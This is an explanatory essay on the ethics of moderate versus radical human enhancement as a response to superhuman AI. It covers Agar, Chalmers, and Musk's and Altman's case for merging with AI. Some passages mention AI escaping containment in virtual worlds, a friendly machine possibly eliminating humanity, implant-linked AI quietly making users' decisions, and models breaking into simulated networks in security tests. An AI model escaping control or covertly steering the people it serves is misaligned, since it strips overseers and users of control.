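# Moderate or radical human enhancement as a response to superhuman AI

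## What moderate and radical enhancement mean, and how AI entered the debate

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a human capacity, such as memory, strength or lifespan, above what is normal for human beings. Philosophers have long argued about its ethics, mostly with athletes, patients and future children in mind. Artificial intelligence added a new motive, because some writers hold that if machines come to outperform people, people must improve themselves far beyond their present limits, or join their minds to the machines, to keep mattering. Others accept modest improvements but reject any that would take a person far outside the human range.

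An early public exchange on the subject took place in September 2001, when the British newspaper The Independent reported on an interview that the physicist Stephen Hawking had given to the German magazine Focus (Carrell 2001). According to the report, Hawking expected computers to surpass human intelligence and perhaps to dominate the world. He suggested that targeted genetic engineering could improve human intelligence in response, or that engineers could connect computers to the brain so that they stayed under human control. Genetic engineering would take a long time, but Hawking thought people should pursue it "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones".

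Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, replied on 5 September. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001) he accepted Hawking's forecast but rejected the genetic remedy. He argued that genetic change through the birth cycle would be "absurdly slow", because machines would surpass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up. Gene therapy for adults would not help much either, because a brain built from DNA would remain slow and limited. By Kurzweil's figure, electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the electrochemical circuits between neurons. He did favour linking the brain directly to computers, using nanobots, microscopic robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons. But he expected even this to help for only a couple of extra decades, until about the middle of the century. After that, he expected the hybrid brain to be almost entirely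 non-biological, with a "pretty trivial" biological part.

Part of the disagreement came from a bad translation. On 14 September, *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) circulated the original wording, which Kurzweil's website had obtained from Hawking. In it, Hawking already calls genetic engineering slow, because the effect of a change to the genetic code takes about 18 years to see, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. On those figures, computers double twelve times, a gain of about 4,000 times, while one altered child grows up. Hawking instead called for urgent work on a direct connection between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence. Kurzweil said that this was closer to his own thinking. In October, Highfield (2001) of the Daily Telegraph suggested to Hawking that he disapproved of genetically modified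 humans, yet thought them inevitable and also necessary, because he feared that AI would overtake human intelligence. Hawking's answer repeated the original wording almost exactly.

In the newspaper version, people change themselves to stay ahead of machines, whereas in Hawking's own wording they connect themselves to machines so that the two do not end up in opposition. A technology could be quite good at preventing that opposition without keeping people ahead of machines.

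### Enhancement, moderate and radical

In ordinary speech, "enhancement" means improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), in a version from November 2025, gives its usual meaning in the ethical literature as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. Whether an intervention counts therefore depends on its use. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. A brain implant could likewise be treatment if it restored someone's speech and enhancement if it sped up a healthy person's work. The usual meaning also excludes tools that stay outside the body, so someone who asks an AI system for help with a contract has external assistance and has not been enhanced, even if the contract turns out much better.

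Nicholas Agar, the New Zealand philosopher whose work is central to this debate, defines enhancement as moving a capacity beyond the normal human range, and tries to keep the question of whether that is good separate. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, notes the awkward result that a drug that let people gain weight far beyond the normal range would count as an enhancement. Agar seems to adopt a fix from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which counts only certain capacities, such as intelligence or stamina, but this brings back a value judgement. This is a real problem for the general theory, but it matters little here, because the capacities people want to raise in response to AI are mostly intellectual ones that anyone would include.

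Agar then distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) quotes both definitions from the opening of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Moderate enhancement improves a person's important traits and powers "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". Radical enhancement improves them "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". A genetic modification that gave an ordinary person the prowess of a present-day elite athlete would be moderate. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats Agar's example of radical enhancement, a runner who finishes a marathon in fifteen minutes, at nearly 170 kilometres an hour. In an earlier book, Agar used real people to mark the upper end of the human range: Albert Einstein for intellect, Usain Bolt for sprinting, and Jeanne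 Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997, for longevity.

Under these definitions, enhancement begins when a capacity exceeds what is *normal* for humans, and it becomes radical only when the capacity far exceeds what is *possible* for them. Moderate enhancement can therefore be a very large change. A person of average ability who came to reason like Einstein would still be only moderately enhanced. Agar admits that the boundary between moderate and radical enhancement is unclear, and he aims his arguments at the clear cases.

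Whether an enhancement is moderate or radical depends only on the level of ability it produces. Genes, drugs and neural implants can each produce either kind, so neither of Hawking's proposals is moderate or radical as it stands. A link that gave its user an excellent human memory would be moderate, while one that let a mind keep up with a machine thousands of times faster would be near the radical extreme.

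### Three camps

Writers on enhancement often place views on a spectrum between two extremes. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) puts strong opposition to all enhancement at one end and support for all possible enhancement at the other, and calls the positions in between "biomoderate". In *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, Giubilini and Sanyal (2015) similarly divide views into permissive, restrictive and conservative. Few people hold exactly either extreme view, and the labels below mark tendencies.

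Transhumanists favour using technology to take humans well beyond their present limits. Kurzweil hopes that it will free people from the constraints of biology. Because machine intelligence derives from human intelligence, he sees AI as the next step in the evolution of a civilisation of humans and their technology, not as a fate to avoid. Bostrom has defended enhancement as both moral and rational. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) of Agar's *Humanity's End*, Bostrom expects posthumans, the beings that radical enhancement might produce, to go on enjoying quantum physics and chess. Agar attributes to Kurzweil and others in the movement a view he calls the objective ideal of enhancement. On this view, further gains in capacity may bring smaller and smaller benefits, but they never leave the person worse off.

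Bioconservatives oppose enhancement in general, usually to protect human nature, dignity or equality. Those most often cited are Leon Kass, Michael Sandel, Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas. They do not object to medicine as such. Kass fears that a biomedical intervention works on a person who plays no part in the change, whereas someone who trains or studies can understand how the improvement comes about. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Frances Kamm, is that a person who chooses an enhancement after reflection is hardly passive. Sandel and Habermas doubt that a success owed largely to biomedical intervention is worth as much as an unaided one. Kass and Fukuyama also find much to admire in human beings as they are, including their weaknesses. None of these concerns depends on how capable machines are, so the arrival of strong AI does not answer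 them, though it may increase the disadvantages of refusing enhancement.

Moderate critics accept moderate enhancement and reject the radical kind. Agar came to this position gradually. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), he defended parents' freedom to enhance their future children and argued against Kass. By *Humanity's End* (2010), he was warning that radical enhancement could end humanity as a species with its own values. He fears that radically enhanced people would share few of the attachments that make a human life worth living, and that posthumans might treat people who stay as they are roughly as humans now treat other animals. Instead of the objective ideal, he defends an anthropocentric one, on which the benefit to a person can rise with capacity up to a point and then fall. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of intelligence: an extra 100 IQ points might be good for someone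 and an extra 500 bad. The point at which the benefit starts to fall, if there is one, depends on the capacity.

Agar concedes that vastly better minds would speed up science and find cures for cancer and heart disease. In Bronstein's account, he also allows that even a machine programmed to be friendly might find reasons to eliminate humanity. He argues that the losses from radical enhancement would still outweigh the gains, but he relies heavily on predictions about how enhanced people would think and feel. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found those predictions too speculative to settle anything, and added that Romans and segregationists had also seen the changes they resisted as threats to their fundamental values. That is a fair warning against trusting alarm alone, but the objection about speculation also applies to transhumanists, whose confidence that posthumans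 will still like chess is a prediction of the same sort.

### How far superhuman AI is a fact

Superhuman AI outperforms the best humans, either in one field or in nearly all of them. The first kind has existed since at least 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by evaluating about 200 million positions a second. By December 2026, AI had matched or surpassed leading specialists at a number of much more open-ended tasks.

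Mathematics provides the clearest record. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI added a top level, Tier 4, to its benchmark FrontierMath. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. Each spent some weeks on research in their own speciality, then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best model at the launch solved about 5%, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no earlier system had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. Every problem had a human author who knew the answer, so the model exceeds human ability here chiefly in its range. A number theorist who could write one such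 problem would probably be unable to solve those in topology and algebraic geometry too.

Open problems are a harder test, because no human has the answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that mathematicians had still not settled in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each, and required that a computer verify the proofs. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other systems settled none. AI had already helped to answer other open questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and credited the discovery to work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

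AI's ability is still uneven, even in a field where it is this strong. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours without human help. The best system, which an academic team built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Expert reviewers thought much less of the writing, and judged that only four of the model's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

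Computer security shows how quickly AI can improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. In April 2026 a model completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, without human help and by routes that nobody had planted. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no one was defending the network. The result shows that the models are very skilled and fast at a difficult professional task, but not how they compare with the best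 human intruders.

These results do not show that AI is superior in nearly everything, which is a much larger claim. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the state of the art in software engineering, science and professional work, but that ranks it against other models. Hawking and Kurzweil were both concerned with general superiority, with machines that might take over or leave biological thought behind altogether. Most of the pressure to enhance comes from that prospect. Chess players have lived with superior machines since the 1990s without altering their brains. A person outclassed in one field can still turn to another, but would lose that option if AI became better at nearly everything.

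### The questions in order

Anyone judging a proposal for enhancement should first ask what it is for. Staying ahead of AI, keeping some control over it and remaining employable are different aims, and the 2001 exchange shows how easily they are confused. The next question is what level of ability the aim requires, since that makes the proposal moderate or radical, whatever technology it uses. The possible harm to the person can be weighed only after that, because Agar's main objections apply to radical enhancement and leave moderate enhancement with little more than the ordinary risks of a medical procedure.

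The proposal also has to work. Kurzweil, who wanted to link brains to computers, expected the link to keep pace with AI for a couple of decades, which raises the question of what a person should give up for that. Even if an enhancement works, external assistance may achieve the same result without changing the brain or genome, and the user can stop using it. The remaining question is whether enhancement by some people, or by one country, would push their rivals to follow and so start or intensify a race.

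## The argument that only merging with AI can keep humans relevant

The link between brains and computers that Hawking and Kurzweil discussed in 2001 is now a business, and several people who build AI give much the same reason for wanting it. They rarely set the reasoning out in full, but it comes to this:

1. Superhuman AI, better than people at nearly everything, is coming.
2. Humans who stay as they are will then become irrelevant.
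3. Becoming irrelevant would be very bad.
4. Only merging with AI can prevent it.
5. So humans should merge with AI.

Merging means joining human minds with AI through brain implants, gradual replacement of parts of the brain, or uploading, which transfers a mind to a computer. The conclusion also depends on the assumption, which supporters usually leave out, that merging would harm people less than irrelevance would.

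### Who holds it

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He lists four options for people in a world with AI more intelligent than any human: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He dismisses extinction at once. Isolation would mean little contact between people and AI, perhaps because one or the other lived in a virtual world, and he expects many people would dislike being cut off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority would mean sharing a world with AI without being its equal. Chalmers doubts this would work, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he thinks it would also threaten the significance of human lives. Machines that put human happiness above everything else might make inferiority more attractive, but he would still much prefer to be their peer. That leaves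 integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers did not think adding a device to the brain would be enough in the long run. To match the speed and capacity of machines, people would "probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely", either by replacing the brain part by part or by scanning it and running the result on a computer. He discusses separately, and at length, whether the person would survive this. His case is more modest than the numbered argument, since he asks which of four futures a self-interested person would like best and does not claim that only integration avoids disaster.

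Elon Musk has done the most to popularize the argument. His company Neuralink develops brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or sending signals to it. Axios, in *Elon Musk*, reported his view that humans must merge with machines to overcome an "existential threat" from AI. Musk pointed out that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into small habitats and zoos. He also had the political aim of stopping governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence.

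In 2024 Musk added a more technical reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said that a person's communication averages less than one bit per second over a day, while an AI system could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. Even a friendly AI would get bored waiting, he said, and dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to increase the human rate. Musk wants to begin with patients who have damaged neurons, since they have the most to gain from a risky device. He would consider healthy people once thousands of patients have used it for years with little harm. Vance's *The Merge*, written for LIFE magazine, profiles the first patient, who can move a cursor with his mind. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports Musk's statement in January 2026 that he would increase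 production that year so that people could keep pace with superintelligent AI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also borrowed from biology in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He predicted that superhuman AI would arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. If two species both want to dominate and only one can, he argued, they will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humans might serve as a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. But he used the word "merge" very loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought that phones and social media had already begun it. Altman returned to the idea in a 2025 blog post, from which TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes the remark that "the merge happens slowly". By May 2026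 he was describing OpenAI's purpose as building tools that augment people and do not replace them, which The Nation (2026) found hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay.

Altman has also helped to found a company in this field, Merge Labs. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investing in the company's first funding round. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the round at about $250 million, with Bain Capital and the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell reportedly among the other investors. The founders include three researchers in the field, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and Altman takes part in a personal capacity. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the company wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence through interfaces that carry far more information than present ones,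 and OpenAI will work with it on AI models for scientific research. The announcement promises new ways to communicate, learn and use AI, but does not mention conflict between species or human survival, so someone could back Merge Labs for its stated purpose while rejecting every premise of the argument above.

Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligent AI, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence.

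D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, made this argument at the TED conference in 2026. According to Recall's summary of the talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), he began with cells that survived by merging about two billion years ago, after photosynthesis had filled the world with oxygen and caused a mass extinction. One of the merged cells became the mitochondrion, which supplies complex cells with energy. Phoenix sees the union of humans and AI as the next such transition, and expects AI that stays separate to replace people. He also predicted that a colleague would get a brain chip first, and that holdouts would give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). That prediction relies on rivalry between people, which would be a motive to merge even if AI threatened nobody.

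The biological comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and can no longer live on its own. TED's description of the talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, says that people need to "eat the AI", which assumes that humans will be the host cell and AI the bacterium.

### Five aims

"Relevance" covers at least five different aims, and the speakers move between them freely.

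Control of AI means people can decide what AI systems do and can stop them. Musk's comparison with the other primates concerns control, as did Hawking's wish for a link that would keep computers from opposing humans. Control is largely collective. A few people with excellent implants might keep AI in check, for everyone's benefit or for their own, while a billion people with modest implants might have no influence over it.

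Economic usefulness means somebody will still pay for a person's work. An implant would secure this only if the person and the AI together outperformed the AI alone by enough to cover the person's wages. Understanding means following what AI does, and why, well enough to judge it. Standing means that AI systems or other people count a person as an equal, or at least as someone whose wishes matter. Chalmers had standing in mind when he wanted to be a peer.

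Finally, people want a life that feels worthwhile. Work provides some of this as well as money, and Sterri's *AI and the Transition Paradox* distinguishes the two. If AI does most tasks better and more cheaply, people lose their main income and whatever meaning, mastery, belonging and status their jobs gave them. The wealth that AI produces could replace the income, but it is much less clear that a payment could replace mastery.

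An enhancement can serve one of these aims and fail another. Suppose an implant let an office worker direct AI systems by thought, ten times faster than by typing. The worker might keep a job for longer, but would understand the systems no better. A drug that gave the same worker the intellect of a great scientist could let them follow much more of what AI does, but they could still earn nothing from it if a machine did the work for a few dollars. A complete upload might offer both usefulness and standing, yet take away the attachments that made the person's life worth living.

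Merging could even reduce control. Altman's examples of a merge in progress are phones that tell people what to do and feeds that determine how they feel, and he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. The interfaces OpenAI has in mind would rely on AI to infer the user's intentions from limited and noisy signals. According to Recall's summary, Phoenix expects that people who integrate deeply with AI will find it harder to tell their own thoughts from the AI's. If so, a person could feel in control while the AI made many of the decisions.

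### Testing the first three premises

As a technical forecast, the first premise has become harder to dispute. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In July 2026 Musk said that AI might surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). But Musk, Altman and Wang are all building this AI, so their forecasts are partly statements of what they intend to do. Chalmers argued only that superintelligence would come "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include a decision by people to prevent the research.

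Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should not let anyone build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the computing power that developers can use to train and run a system, and he thinks the cap is enforceable because few companies can make the necessary chips. He would also make developers liable for harm caused by the most dangerous systems. They could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties, such as a program that excels at designing proteins but does nothing else. If this worked, general superhuman AI would not arrive, and the first premise of the argument for merging would be false.

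A common objection is that such limits would demand too much of governments. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* warns that they would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It expects society to take its chances with AI for now, and hopes that merging people and machines faster will help humans keep their hold on the world. Enforcement would be a real burden, but supporters of merging can't reject limits just because global agreement is out of reach, since Altman ended his essay by asking for worldwide coordination on the merge itself. A more important difference is that a cap fails if one capable country ignores it, while a company can start selling implants as soon as one country's regulators approve them.

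Whether the first premise can be refused also depends on who is deciding. A government can adopt a policy of preventing superhuman AI, but someone deciding whether to have an operation has to estimate how likely it is to arrive, regardless of what he or she would prefer.

Musk himself has given a reason to doubt the second premise. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the cortex, the thinking and planning part of the brain, is much smarter than the limbic system, which he treats as the seat of basic drives, but spends much of its effort trying to keep the limbic system happy. In a benign future, AI might do the same for humans, who would matter as a "source of will". People could then keep a kind of control without coming close to the machines' intelligence. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and cannot be separated, whereas AI would serve human wishes only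 if its designers succeeded in building it that way. Still, the designers have at least some influence over how AI turns out, unlike gorillas, which had none over humans.

How bad irrelevance would be depends on what relevance is meant to protect. Losing control of AI could kill everyone, which almost any ethical view would count as very bad. Losing paid work would ruin a household with no other income but might be a relief to one with plenty. Most people rely on medicines and aircraft they do not understand, and this troubles them little as long as somebody does. It would be more serious if nobody could check what AI was doing. The loss of standing is harder to judge, though most people respect themselves without being the cleverest person they know. A life that no longer felt worthwhile would plainly be bad, but Chalmers gives little argument for his claim that inferiority threatens to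 make life feel that way.

The argument goes wrong when its supporters use job loss, the most likely harm, to make the second premise plausible and extinction, the worst harm, to make the third frightening. Each premise may be true of one aim, such as keeping jobs or avoiding extinction, but the conclusion follows only if all of them are true of the same aim.

### Whether only merging would help

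The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, though the loose use of "merge" makes it seem easier. If friendship with a chatbot counts as merging, as Altman allowed, or if a person with a phone is already a cyborg, as Musk says, then people may well need to merge to cope with AI. But that is only external assistance, which gives nobody a reason to have brain surgery. If merging means implants or uploading, the conclusion is substantial, and supporters have to show that nothing milder would be enough.

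There are also proposals for keeping control of AI without merging with it. Chalmers recommended giving AI values friendly to humans, going slowly, and first testing systems in virtual worlds that contain as little information about people as possible. He thought a superintelligence could almost certainly escape such a world, but that the method would be useful with earlier systems. He also noted that people might become superintelligent only after superhuman AI existed, perhaps because its designers had made it value human enhancement. In that case, people would already depend on the goodwill of AI when they merged, so merging could not have kept them safe until then.

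It is also unclear what merging would preserve. Truthdig's essay *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that the future Altman hopes for would itself end the human species. This objection is too hasty because it equates a voluntary change with a massacre, and people who chose to become something else would not have been killed. Yet if Chalmers is right that humans would probably have to give up the biological brain to match machines, the beings who stayed relevant would be human only in a loose sense.

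### Agar's exception for catastrophe

Nicholas Agar, a moderate critic of radical enhancement, accepts that an extreme enough danger could justify it. The philosopher John Danaher had pointed out that children born with radical genetic enhancements would have no earlier human self to lose. In an open letter, *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) agreed and added that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman. He defended parents who would rather have human children, because a child who finds its parents contemptibly primitive may not have much of a relationship with them. But if having posthuman children were the only way to avoid the apocalypse, he wrote, "then I say go for it".

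Elsewhere in the letter, Agar considers an adult who can escape death only through radical enhancement. He compares this to jumping out of a car that is speeding towards a cliff, which makes sense because staying in the car is even riskier. That doesn't make jumping out of cars good for people in general, and Agar still thinks it reasonable to prefer surviving as a moderately enhanced human.

He therefore accepts that the losses from radical enhancement, however serious, can be outweighed, but not that AI has created such a case. His exception is also much too narrow to support the argument for merging. It applies only to an apocalypse, not to the loss of a career or a place at the top of the intellectual order. It also requires that there be no other way out, and a workable cap on AI, or AI that reliably did what people wanted, would provide one.

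A supporter of merging can fairly reply that real choices are seldom so clear. Radical enhancement might lower the chance of a catastrophe by only a few percentage points. The letter has no rule for that case, but the car example is already a comparison of risks, so Agar cannot insist on certainty. He would have to ask how much the danger falls, what people lose in exchange, and whether a measure with smaller losses would reduce the danger as much.

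Timing counts against genetic enhancement as a remedy. Hawking allowed about 18 years for a genetic change to show its effect, but Musk expects AI to surpass human intelligence in about five. Posthuman children conceived today would be about four years old by then, and the child Wang is waiting to have would be younger still.

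## How to tell moderate from radical enhancement

Agar would accept radical enhancement to avert a catastrophe, but he accepts a good deal of moderate enhancement even in ordinary circumstances, so it matters which kind a proposal is. He distinguishes the two by comparing the result with the present human range. Other writers consider how far a person would move from their starting point, or whether the change would replace what the person cares about. These tests give the same result in easy cases, but not for large gains in intelligence or much longer lives.

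### The human range

The range test uses Agar's definition, so the limit is the best that anyone can do. The magazine The Philosopher describes a looser usage that measures enhancement from the average, such as going from an IQ of about 100 to over 170. By Agar's definition that could still be moderate, since a few people already score about that high.

The test is fairly easy to apply, because there are records of how fast people have run and how long they have lived. Blackford, who is much more sympathetic to radical enhancement than Agar, gives a further reason to take the limit seriously. People often make choices that will change their values, such as having children, joining the army or training as a doctor, but they have some idea of what to expect because they have watched parents, soldiers and doctors. Radical enhancement has no such role models, because nobody has yet lived far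 outside the human range.

The range therefore marks roughly the limit of human experience. That is useful to know, but it is a poor guide to how much an enhancement would change someone. The best living mathematician could describe what it is like to work at that level, but not what it would be like to reach it suddenly at forty.

### The person's own starting point

An enhancement is radical under the starting-point test if it makes a person very different from how he or she started. Brennan argues that Agar's objections are really about such changes. He separates radical enhancement, which is a level of ability, from "radically enhancing effects", which are large changes within one person's life. An adult who suddenly became vastly more intelligent might lose touch with old friends and projects, but someone who had the same intelligence from infancy would have no earlier life to lose touch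 with.

Brennan therefore requires the effects of any new enhancement to be moderate compared with the recipient's own baseline. He would measure that baseline from age two at the earliest, because younger children have only a rudimentary identity and later remember almost nothing of those years.

It is hard to say how far is too far. Cassioli and Balconi (2023), in *Degree of enhancement*, propose a formula. For each ability that an enhancement affects, they divide the change, Δn, by the unenhanced level, n. They multiply the result by a weight, k, for the importance of that ability, and by p, the probability that a member of the relevant population could reach the enhanced level unaided. Then they add up the results:

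degree of enhancement = k₁(Δn₁/n₁)p₁ + k₂(Δn₂/n₂)p₂ + …

If a drug let someone memorise 30 words instead of 20, Δn/n would be 0.5. Cassioli and Balconi want a rarer result to count as a greater enhancement, but multiplying by p has the opposite effect. A feat that nobody could manage unaided has a p of zero, so it scores zero. Dividing by p would make rarer results score higher, but the same feat would then have no finite score. Proportions also make little sense for IQ, which has no true zero. Test designers set the average at 100 by convention, so a person whose IQ rises from 100 to 160 has not become 60% more intelligent.

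The full formula also includes the change in how the person rates the experience, multiplying (1 + that change) by (1 + the sum above). Leaving p aside, if an enhancement doubled someone's performance but lowered the rating by 0.5, the total would be 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for no enhancement. With a single number, the loss that Agar worries about most can therefore go unnoticed.

### What the person cares about

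By the values test, a change is radical if it replaces what the person cares about. The idea comes from Agar, who thinks radical enhancement is dangerous because it risks what he calls transformative change. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, explains this as a change in someone's mental or physical characteristics that causes and justifies a significant shift in how they evaluate their experiences, beliefs and achievements. Agar illustrates it with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over. The victims keep all their memories but can no longer love anyone, and they think they are much better off.

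Davies argues in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that what matters is how important a value is to the person who holds it, not how typical it is of the species. Davies imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are well within the human range, but she still has a reason to avoid becoming one.

This test comes closest to the harm that moderate critics fear, but it is also the hardest to apply. Nobody can measure beforehand how a person's concerns will change, and asking the person afterwards may not help, since the victims in the film were satisfied too. Not every change of values can count as radical either, because growing up would then be radical. Agar accepts that some transformative changes are good, including a child's maturing.

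Values can also shift without any ability rising. *Normal Human Variation* (Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) describes an experiment with citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The drug made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several others, but only if they already had a lot of empathy. This was a small shift in judgement about hypothetical cases and did not replace anyone's values, but it supports the paper's wider argument that enhancement could have a radical impact on human life while staying entirely within the normal range.

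### Where the tests disagree

A treatment that gave an average adult the ability of the best living mathematician would be moderate by the range test, since somebody already has that ability. It would be radical by the starting-point test, because a person who used to struggle with algebra would now follow research that only a few hundred people understand. The values test gives no clear answer. Agar expects that greater intelligence would make people lose interest in much of what they used to enjoy. Davies thinks this conclusion is too hasty, because a music lover might abandon Bach for something far more complex but would probably still love music.

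Doubling the human lifespan, by contrast, would be radical by the range test, because most people would live well past the 122 years that Jeanne Calment reached. But it might leave their values intact. Agar has argued that people who did not age would become afraid of ordinary risks, such as driving to the cinema, because they would have so many more years to lose. Davies doubts this, and adds that even if Agar were right, the change would be only indirect.

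He explains the difference with the example of Petra, a woman who wants to hunt tigers. If she gives up the idea because hunting them is illegal, she still wishes she could do it, but if she comes to see it as cruel, she no longer wants to. The fearful long-lived person is like Petra in the first case. He or she stays at home because of the danger but is as fond of his or her partner as ever, whereas radical cognitive enhancement might change the fondness itself.

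The table applies the tests to six cases. It assumes that the adults are healthy and that the one who gains 60 IQ points starts at 100.

| Case | Human range | Own starting point | What the person cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gain of 5 IQ points by embryo selection | Moderate | No earlier level to compare | Nothing yet to replace |
| Gain of 60 IQ points in an adult | Moderate | Radical | Uncertain |
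| Cursor-control implant | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 200-year life | Radical | Radical, but gradual | Probably moderate |
| Upload running faster than a brain | Radical | Radical | Probably radical in time |

The stimulant is the easiest case to classify, but the answer can depend on which capacity is considered. Cassioli and Balconi note that Ritalin may improve concentration but reduce creativity.

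Embryo selection is unusual because it doesn't change anyone. The parents choose one embryo over others, so the resulting child never had a lower score and can only be compared with a brother or sister who was never born. The gain is also small, since 5 points on the usual IQ scale would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

A gain of 60 points would take the adult from an average IQ to a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. Anyone who started at 150 would end up at 210, beyond anything IQ tests can reliably measure, and the range test would probably give a different answer for them. The same treatment can therefore be moderate for one patient and radical for another, even though the test uses the same limit for everybody.

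An implant that moves a cursor is treatment for a paralysed patient. Whether it is a moderate or radical enhancement for a healthy user depends on how one describes the capacity. People can already move a cursor well with a hand and a mouse, but no unenhanced human can move one by thought alone. If the capacity is described as moving a cursor by thought alone, even a slow and clumsy implant would exceed the human range.

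The same difficulty will come up with other implants. *Beyond Humanity?* (Jotterand, 2011), a review of a book by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, quotes Buchanan's definition of biomedical enhancement, which covers new capacities as well as improvements to old ones. The table describes the implant by what it lets the user achieve. This seems the more sensible choice, since a new way to get an ordinary result is hardly radical.

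An implant that only reads signals counts as moderate on values. Devices that send signals into the brain need more careful assessment. Brennan cites patients treated for conditions such as Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver current to the brain. Some felt unlike themselves afterwards and wondered whether a new trait came from them or from the device.

A 200-year life is radical by the starting-point test because it more than doubles most people's life expectancy. But the person would live it one year at a time and might notice no difference at forty. Agar doubts that human memory could preserve a person's identity for 200 years. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that enhancement might strengthen memory too. If Agar is right, the 200-year life would do worse on values than the table suggests.

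An upload that copied a brain perfectly would begin with the same values as the original person, but its speed would cause trouble. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would live through almost three years in a day, and a friend's one-minute answer would seem to take nearly 17 hours. At first the change would be indirect, like the long-lived person's fear of the cinema. It is hard to believe that the friendship would still matter as much after a few subjective centuries, which would take only a few months at that speed.

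### The objection that the line is vague

Agar's phrase "greatly exceed" has no exact meaning, and McBain complains that Agar's book doesn't make clear where moderate enhancement ends. Brennan compares the problem to the puzzle about heaps. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but people can still recognise one. In the same way, telepathy and the ability to run at 100 miles an hour are clearly radical. Blackford says people could argue about whether a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds was radical, but not about a technology that gave them the speed of a cheetah.

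How far an enhancement exceeds the human record does not settle whether an in-between case is moderate or radical. Brennan finds nothing particularly radical about a vertical jump of 10 feet, although it would beat the record of 5.4 feet by 85%. A 200-year life would beat Calment's by only 64% but seems much more radical, probably because a longer life affects almost everything a person does, including when to marry, work and have children, while a higher jump affects very little.

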